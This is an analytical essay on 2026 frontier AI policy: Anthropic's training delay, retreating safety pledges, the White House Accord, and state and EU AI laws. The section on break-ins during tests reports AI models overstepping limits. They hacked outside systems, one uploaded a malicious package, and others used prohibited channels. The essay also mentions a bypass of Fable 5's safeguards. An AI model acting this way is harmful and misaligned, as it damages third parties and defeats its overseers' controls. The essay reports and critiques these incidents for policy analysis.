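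A company that holds back a release loses revenue and protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't necessarily slow the race. Anthropic told Axios that it had no plans to release a stronger model it called Model 2, and that such exploratory models were a normal part of its research. Its staff were already using Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data. The model could therefore help build its successors while customers and rivals had no access to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of hidden progress undermines pacing.

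On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a delay to development itself. Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time to improve alignment and security, and Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt.

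The AI Futures Project, whose scenario supplied the inputs for Gan's model, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because research continues during the six weeks, and Anthropic can use whatever it learns when the training run starts. The 14-day wait looks more valuable because it would apply again to each new model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the takeoff, the group expects it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

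Amodei and the forecasters may both be right, because they are measuring different things. A company can lose customers by releasing a product six weeks late, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. Given the value Gan put on a head start, a developer six weeks behind two rivals that are level with each other would have a 31 per cent chance of winning the commercial prize instead of 33 per cent. The forecasters' figure also doesn't include what Anthropic's staff achieve during the delay. If the staff make the weights much harder to steal, the delay will have been worth more than three days. Still, Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and no company could sustain that alone.

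Outsiders also have to take the delay largely on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The strongest evidence for the delay is the company's October securities filing, which already mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect the weights. False statements to investors could bring legal penalties, so a law written for another purpose makes this voluntary measure more credible.

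### Promises that gave way

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to halt further scaling or deployment if a model approached certain dangerous abilities before adequate safeguards were ready. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilateral pauses. According to PC Gamer's summary, the company reasoned that such a pause is more or less pointless while everyone else continues.

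The reason is fair, since a company that takes care alone also does badly in the payoff table for companies A and B. But competitors were already racing when Anthropic made the promise, which was valuable only if Anthropic would keep it when doing so hurt. In June, Anthropic called on the major developers to slow down or pause, but it offered to slow down itself only if every rival did the same. The November delay has no such condition, so Anthropic has now given up some time without waiting for others. However, it describes its new measures as experiments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, and can end them whenever it likes.

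Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute says all four companies had banned military work but have turned towards it since 2024. This is weaker evidence about safety, because military work can be lawful and even desirable, but it shows how quickly a company can drop a published restriction once a large customer wants what it forbids.

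Discretion has some advantages over a fixed promise, since a threshold that a company wrote in 2023 might trigger a pause over a harmless ability and miss a dangerous one. But rivals can't plan around a decision that a company makes privately and may reverse. In the models of repeated competition, firms pace themselves because they expect others to do so, and only a commitment that others can predict and check supports that expectation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit for AI standards, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) about an earlier slowdown at Anthropic. He called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

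Anthropic's reports about itself have also drawn criticism. In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR in, although it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other developers. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had reached its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

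On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce severe risks from AI, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November. The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the abandoned pause.

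In his general defence, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei argues that a careful company near the front can make the rest of the industry safer, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The signatories and Amodei therefore agree on more of the facts than the statement suggests. They disagree about whether Anthropic's influence on its rivals' safety outweighs its contribution to the race, and nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

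### Break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026, several developers failed at a much more basic precaution, and their models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its testers had told the Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

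An internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models. OpenAI published details of how its agents had coordinated during the Hugging Face incident (Nolan, 2026). In late September, the New York Times reported that people inside OpenAI had raised safety concerns months before the break-ins started, and that executives had dismissed those concerns. The report appeared while Sam Altman was giving a speech presenting new products (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

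These incidents weaken the case for the market-based strategy because the companies had strong commercial reasons to avoid them. Breaking into another company's systems is embarrassing and could lead to lawsuits, and isolating a test computer from the internet is routine engineering. Haste is a plausible explanation, and the report about OpenAI supports it. But organisations that aren't rushing also misconfigure systems, so the break-ins alone don't prove that competition caused them.

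Anthropic's response disrupted its own work. It paused some of its training environments while it installed live monitoring and strengthened the isolation of its test systems. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams temporarily stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work. Anthropic took these steps after outsiders had already suffered the break-ins. Responding afterward may be tolerable for incidents of this size, but it would be too late for an irreversible accident.

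### The White House Accord

The break-ins also prompted the government to act. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document of voluntary commitments. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

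Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that it does not hack other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
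- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

The layers of oversight address a real weakness, because an auditor and a board committee might still hear of a safety team's warning if executives ignore it. The reference to hacking also responds directly to the summer's incidents. But the Accord has no penalties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". It also sets no limit on the speed of development, so, as Gan concluded, it won't slow the race.

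The companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord sets no common auditor or testing method, which leaves room for the lenient inspections that worried critics of private regulation. None of the four layers requires a company to publish an auditor's report. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that sign them and publicly verifiable. The Accord improves on the 2023 promises by making specific people in each company responsible for the controls. But it repeats their mistake on public verification, and the word "robust" in its first layer is as vague as anything in them.

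Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by agreeing to host evaluators with access similar to an employee's. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the evaluators have received less access than that in practice because even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of such evaluators with banking supervisors, because supervisors are effective only when backed by serious government penalties. This objection seems right for a company determined to ignore its evaluators. But METR published an unwelcome finding even though it had no power to penalize Anthropic, so access without penalties can at least inform customers, investors and legislators.

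The signatories disagree about what they have achieved. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. The document leaves open the possibility of making its measures law later.

### Whether customers and investors reward safety

Amodei believes that competition for recruits already rewards good practice. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the candidate to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, Amodei writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei reports that a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers and the media.

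This mechanism is believable because the best researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. But the account comes from a chief executive with an interest in it, and Mowshowitz objects that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise its safety practices to show that they would fit in, which would lead rival companies to overestimate how much candidates care about those practices. Companies can also respond to candidates' concerns by copying practices that are visible and easy to adopt.

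There is less evidence about customers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that more organisations are adopting policies for responsible AI, but that progress is not keeping pace with the spread of AI. An organisation with such a policy won't necessarily pay more for a safer model. Anthropic's sales don't show whether customers value safety either, because Anthropic has the best safety grade but also sells some of the most capable models. A better test would follow buyers who chose between models of similar price and ability but different safety records.

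Anthropic's share price offers a more direct measure. It rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, but the stock was already volatile, having fallen below its issue price of $83 the week before. The shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading, as Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, relays from Reuters, so about half of the day's gain came later, when investors already knew about the delay. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy the stock, according to Tech Trenches. Investors didn't panic over a six-week delay, but one day's trading is too little to show that they reward delay.

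There is no comparable share price to show how investors reacted to the summer's break-ins, because Anthropic did not list its shares until November and OpenAI is still private. In late September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it evidently did not expect the incidents to scare off investors.

In its filing, Anthropic treats safety mainly as a cost, warning investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. It also warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and buyers still paid $81 billion for shares in the largest public offering on record. Companies list even remote risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't reveal how large Anthropic thinks the costs are. But the sale is consistent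 with markets failing to price catastrophes, since shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares.

### Several motives for the same conduct

Even when companies have made real sacrifices, observers can't easily tell why. Anthropic's six-week delay, for example, might reflect Amodei's sincere belief that AI is advancing too fast. The company may also hope that visible care will attract customers and engineers, or that legislators will turn its practices into rules that bind its rivals. Protecting the weights also protects its most valuable property, and a company interested only in profit would accept some delay to do that. Each of these motives would lead to the same delay, and the company may have several of them.

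Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) observes that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, only days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for a public offering. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the offering. The timing fits a cynical view of Anthropic's motives, but it also fits the view that a careful company needs a lot of money to stay at the front. OpenAI did delay its own listing and gave safety as the reason, though only its managers know whether other considerations mattered more.

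According to Nolan, the leading developers met officials at the White House in August, and the meeting produced a voluntary framework for frontier models. The government kept the framework's rules private, Nolan reports. A company that follows such a framework may be responding to its customers or trying to avoid a law. If voluntary commitments work because companies fear regulation, they could weaken once companies become confident that no law is coming.

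Comparing companies gives a little evidence about what shapes their safety practices. Anthropic leads the AI Safety Index and xAI failed it, although they operate in the same country and compete for many of the same customers. Shared market pressure can't explain that difference, so the choices of founders and managers probably matter a good deal. Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, so strict local laws don't guarantee good practice either, although Mistral is smaller and further from the frontier than the American leaders. However, four companies with very different managers all retreated from their promises to pause, and shared competitive pressure is a likelier explanation for that than four unrelated changes of mind.

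If much of the restraint so far comes from conviction, the market-based strategy deserves less credit for it, and the restraint depends on who runs each company. Amodei has more reason than most to defend voluntary action but does not think it is enough. According to Diario TI, Amodei argues that one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public however careful the others are, so compliance should be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine.

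## What AI laws have required and what followed

A legal duty changes a developer's conduct only if four conditions hold. The law has to cover the developer, and it has to require something the developer wouldn't do anyway. Someone has to be able to check whether the developer complies. Breaking the law also has to leave the developer worse off than complying would, even allowing for the chance of not getting caught.

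Aviation law meets these conditions fairly well, since an airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has approved it. The four main laws on the most capable AI models let developers release a model without a regulator's approval, but require them to manage its risks, disclose some of what they know and report certain incidents.

### The four laws side by side

The European Union's AI Act regulates many uses of AI and has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate those models, protect them from theft and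 reduce large-scale dangers.

Three American states have passed narrower laws: California's *SB 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three concern catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The harm must result from the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

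| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market. Extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds as California | Same thresholds as California |
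| Main duties | Documentation and training-data summary. For systemic risk, also evaluation, mitigation and security | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, protect whistleblowers | Framework, model reports, registration | Framework, model reports, registration, whistleblower protection, yearly outside audit |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay (systemic risk only) | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
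| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services, and attorney general | Independent auditor, emergency agency and attorney general |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
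| Start date | Duties in August 2025, enforcement on 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit on 1 January 2028 |

The EU's AI Act takes effect in stages. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the new dates for the rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment. That delay doesn't affect the general-purpose models in the table.

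The state laws let each developer write most of its own rules. A developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets danger thresholds, reduces risks and secures its model weights, but it chooses the thresholds and precautions itself. It can't legally break the framework once it is published, but it can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic's former promise to pause had been part of a framework under SB 53, the company could still have dropped it lawfully.

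### What a breach costs

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing of 2 November. That is about $128,000 a minute, so New York's maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, would equal about eight minutes of revenue. If a test required by Anthropic's framework delayed a product that brings in a tenth of the company's revenue, one day's delay would cost about $18 million in sales. Skipping the test would be profitable even if the company was certain to pay the fine.

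European fines are much larger. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum for providers of general-purpose models at the higher of €15 million and 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Four quarters like Anthropic's latest would bring in $68 billion, and 3 per cent of that is about $2 billion, or eleven days of revenue. But the Act counts turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A full year at that rate would make the maximum fine $168 million, or about 22 hours of the company's current revenue. Fast growth therefore reduces the maximum fine relative to current revenue, at a time when a developer may be taking the greatest risks.

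California and New York legislators reduced the maximum fines in their AI laws before the laws took effect. An earlier version of SB 53 set a maximum of $10 million, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York cut its maximum fines by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The cuts matter less than they seem to, because Anthropic takes in $10 million in revenue every 78 minutes.

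Companies have other reasons to comply. A state lawsuit could embarrass a developer, alarm its customers and help injured people sue it. In Europe, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Losing the European market for a few months would cost a leading developer far more than the fine. But European businesses would also lose the model, so developers may doubt that the Commission would do this.

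### New conduct and old paperwork

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws already in force. According to the bill's text, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law also requires companies to publish a report with each new model, but they can include the information in a system card, the technical document that leading developers usually release anyway. For these companies, much of SB 53 adds a small penalty for failing to do what they already do.

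The law also creates new duties. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They may not make materially false statements about how they manage such risks or punish employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger. They also can't stop publishing their frameworks when doing so becomes inconvenient. This may be the law's most useful effect, because companies have weakened many of their voluntary commitments.

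Nobody outside the government can yet count the incidents companies have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

The break-ins of summer 2026 probably fell outside SB 53's reporting duty altogether. The law defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

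- theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, and there was no known injury. OpenAI's case is less clear. According to etailment, the Commission said OpenAI's models had used websites or communication channels that internal rules prohibited. Breaking a rule isn't necessarily deception, though, and the law also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk.

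In SB 53, California's legislators deliberately limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. This spares officials many trivial reports, but it also means they may not hear about near misses. Boiler inspectors learned mostly from defects that had not yet caused an explosion. A model that breaks into a stranger's computer without hurting anyone is a similar warning. Companies disclosed such cases even though SB 53 did not clearly require it.

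SB 53 has already led to at least one accusation. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework called for. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework. The dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write their own rules, because they can later use vague wording as a defence. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, so the watchdog could not ask a court to settle the matter under SB 53.

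It is hard to find a release that the law clearly changed. SB 53 may have helped slow OpenAI's release of Astra in August, because it penalises developers that ignore thresholds in their own frameworks. But OpenAI had used such thresholds since 2023, and a $1 million fine is too small to explain the delay on its own.

### Europe's first investigation

The Commission moved quickly once it had enforcement powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as a sequence, starting with a request for information. If the answers are inadequate, officials can evaluate the model themselves and then demand corrective measures.

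The AI Office sent its first requests for information under the EU AI Act in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Act requires more of those companies than they were doing voluntarily.

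The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the summer's break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had briefed the Commission before making their incidents public, as The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported in July. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which follows the Euronews report, adds that the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The AI Office's ability to ask for more is an advantage over the voluntary system, in which a company decides when it has disclosed enough. The Commission can fine a provider that supplies incomplete or misleading information.

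It is uncertain whether the Act covers the incidents, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute its scope. The rules for general-purpose models apply to providers that place them on the EU market, but the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face was internal. If the Act doesn't cover such models, European officials may have to wait until a developer offers a model for sale before they can examine it properly, and the developer may have used it for months by then.

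The AI Office also needs staff who can understand the answers. It was adding 38 people when enforcement began, according to the Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), and the Commission is building secure facilities where it can test advanced models itself. Both steps are sensible, but those 38 people must deal with copyright, deepfakes and dozens of companies as well as catastrophic risk. The investigation is still at an early stage, because a request for information comes before formal proceedings and does not establish a breach.

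### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The American government has shown that it can stop a release much faster than any of these laws allow. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026).

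Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody because it saw no other way to be sure of complying with the directive. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic's older models remained available. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced AI.

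Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company considered the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the danger justified it.

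The Fable line returned to the market after the order. On 9 November, Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, for general use with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. It offered the same underlying model, under the name Mythos 5.2, to organisations that applied to use it for cybersecurity or biomedical research.

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that officials wanted to solve a domestic cybersecurity problem and used export controls because these were the strongest tool available at short notice. Allied countries lost access as a side effect. Export controls were also poorly suited to the danger, since an American criminal could exploit a faulty safeguard as easily as a foreign criminal could, while a foreign safety researcher at Anthropic might have been able to help repair it. The order protected the public from American misuse only because Anthropic did more than the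 order required.

The episode is still important evidence for the regulation-based strategy because it shows that a government can take a leading model out of service within a day. A developer facing that threat has much more to lose than $1 million. But the order restricted who could use the models and left American staff free to keep using them for research, so it did little to slow the race. According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

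### Where the laws have gaps

The most serious gap concerns models used only inside a company, because they could speed up AI research long before the public sees them. The state laws require a large developer to address internal use in its framework and to send regulators a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use. But a developer has to publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find that the vast majority of information about how AI companies are automating their research is not subject to any disclosure requirement.

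Congress is considering bills that would narrow this gap. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports about internal models, including those that demonstrate, without prompting, an ability to materially accelerate AI research. The FRONTIER Act, which provides for licensed private verifiers, would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on the risks of internal use. Either bill would give officials earlier warning, but reporting alone would not slow research.

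If a model has open weights, a regulator can order the developer to withdraw it from its own servers but cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded. The developer may also never learn of an accident that one of these copies causes. Rules for open models therefore have to apply mainly before release, but the state laws require no approval at that stage.

These laws cover foreign developers that do business in the jurisdiction. New York's act applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters. Enforcement is harder, because it depends on what the developer has to lose. A Chinese developer with customers and bank accounts in New York has much more to lose than one that only publishes its model weights, and no state can enforce its laws against a secret training run in another country.

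The revenue threshold also leaves out some domestic developers. It protects small businesses, but revenue is a poor measure of danger because a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train the world's most capable model and still escape most duties.

Illinois tries to reduce the gap in knowledge between regulators and companies by requiring an annual audit. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on the result. It can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. And because the audit tests compliance with the law, a company that carefully follows a weak framework could pass.

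Auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack AI safety expertise, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence. The 2028 start date gives companies time to prepare, but audits could be most useful before then.

### Conflict between Washington and the states

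Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could remove much of this system. According to the National Law Review, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, days after President Trump signed an executive order targeting state regulation of AI. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law in court, but it cannot repeal one. Congress can override state laws by passing its own.

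Companies have a reasonable complaint about conflicting requirements. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. So far, though, the three states use the same computing and revenue thresholds and nearly the same definition of danger. Latham & Watkins expects existing compliance programmes to need only modest changes for Illinois.

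The states have also prepared for federal rules. California and New York can let companies report incidents under an equivalent federal system instead of the state's. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal system in place of its whole act, but only if that system also requires comparable audits. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Preemption would improve safety if Congress replaced the state laws with stronger national duties, but if Congress put nothing comparable in their place, developers would be back to voluntary commitments.

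In June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. The review gives officials a chance to learn about models before release, but companies can decline it, so it doesn't replace a legal duty.

### A lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Legislators have not imposed such a block. The non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders, who have warned that AI could threaten humanity.

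The choice of law is understandable because the New York and Illinois acts expressly give private citizens no right to sue over breaches, and only the attorney general can recover SB 53's civil penalties. A general consumer law avoids that obstacle, and an order to stop would change the companies' conduct far more than a fine.

A judge would still have to decide where dangerous development begins, which research could continue and what evidence would justify lifting the order. These decisions are hard for a regulator with technical staff, and harder for a court. An order would also bind only the five defendants. It could create something close to a common rule among leading American developers, but would leave foreign rivals and other American companies free to continue.

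### Amodei's proposal

In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined legislation that would go much further than the state laws. Frontier developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block training that it considered too risky. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

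The risk assessments mostly extend what SB 53 already requires. Mandatory outside testing would be a larger change, since California and New York only require a developer to describe how it uses third parties. The power to block training would go beyond both the state laws and the Fable 5 order, which leave a developer free to train its next model.

The wait is the provision most like the common rule in Gan's model, because it would limit speed for every developer it covered. At 60 to 90 days, it would be four to six times as long as the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. The AI Futures Project expected Anthropic's wait to delay full automation of AI research by two weeks. If that delay grew in proportion, the longer wait would postpone full automation by about nine to thirteen weeks. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that the wait would gain useful time, though far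 less than the years some forecasters think necessary.

Regulators would need good access to enforce the 60-day wait, and the resident evaluators would have to inspect records of internal use. Penalties would also have to be much higher than those in the state laws. New York's maximum first fine equals eight minutes of revenue for a company like Anthropic, which could simply pay it and skip the wait.

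A foreign competitor would not have to wait. If it were six months behind and the leading company stopped all research during each wait, two or three waits would use up the lead. In practice the loss would be smaller, because the leader's staff could keep working with older models. The proposal would be safer for the United States if other countries accepted a similar rule, but it could start without one.

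### Who would benefit from the rules

Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The suspicion is reasonable because an established company can gain from rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Fist and colleagues, who support some preparation for pacing, also warn against creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies.

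The strength of the charge depends on the provision:

| Provision | Developers it would bind | Effect on smaller rivals |
|---|---|---|
| State duties on frameworks, internal-risk summaries and registration, plus Illinois's audit | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | None until they grow past both thresholds |
| State duties on basic model reports and incidents | All developers above 10²⁶ operations | Small, because the basic report needs only facts such as release date and intended uses |
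| EU documentation and training-data summaries | Most providers of general-purpose models | Moderate, because smaller providers have less revenue to cover the work |
| Amodei's outside testing and resident evaluators | Frontier developers | Potentially large for a new competitor near the frontier |
| Amodei's power to block training | Frontier developers | Depends on how officials use it |
| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days | Developers of much stronger models | Depends on which older model regulators use for comparison |

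Few small companies could afford to reach the state laws' computing threshold. If an advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. The laws would not cover a start-up that adapts another developer's model for dentists, unless it does a comparable amount of training itself.

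The burden could be heavier for a company trying to join the leaders. If outside testing and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its latest quarterly rate, but 4 per cent for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million. A public fund that charged companies according to their revenue could remove most of this disadvantage.

The wait could help or hurt challengers, depending on which model regulators used for comparison. If they compared each new model with the best one in the industry, only the leaders would have to wait, and others could catch up. If they compared it with the same company's previous model, a challenger making a large jump would also have to wait, even if its new model was still weaker than Anthropic's. That would protect the leaders' positions for no clear safety benefit.

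The power to block training carries the greatest risk of capture, because using it requires judgement and a single decision could ruin a company. Officials might rely on experts from the leading developers or hope to work for them later. They might also act on political grounds, as critics believe they did when the Pentagon acted against Anthropic. Publishing the criteria, giving written reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court would make favouritism harder, though some technical evidence would have to remain secret.

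The history of the state laws suggests another kind of capture, in which companies weaken a rule instead of using it against rivals. Anthropic supported SB 53, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to the California Assembly. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it. This opposition is evidence against the theory that the industry wanted the law as a barrier to competition.

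The final laws were easier for the largest companies to accept than earlier drafts. Besides the lower fines, New York dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts had included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lobbying may have been one reason, but legislators also wanted consistent rules across states and feared driving companies away. These cuts were not inevitable, since Illinois later passed both protections by 52 votes to 5 in its Senate and 110 to 0 in its House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

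## International talks on AI since 2023

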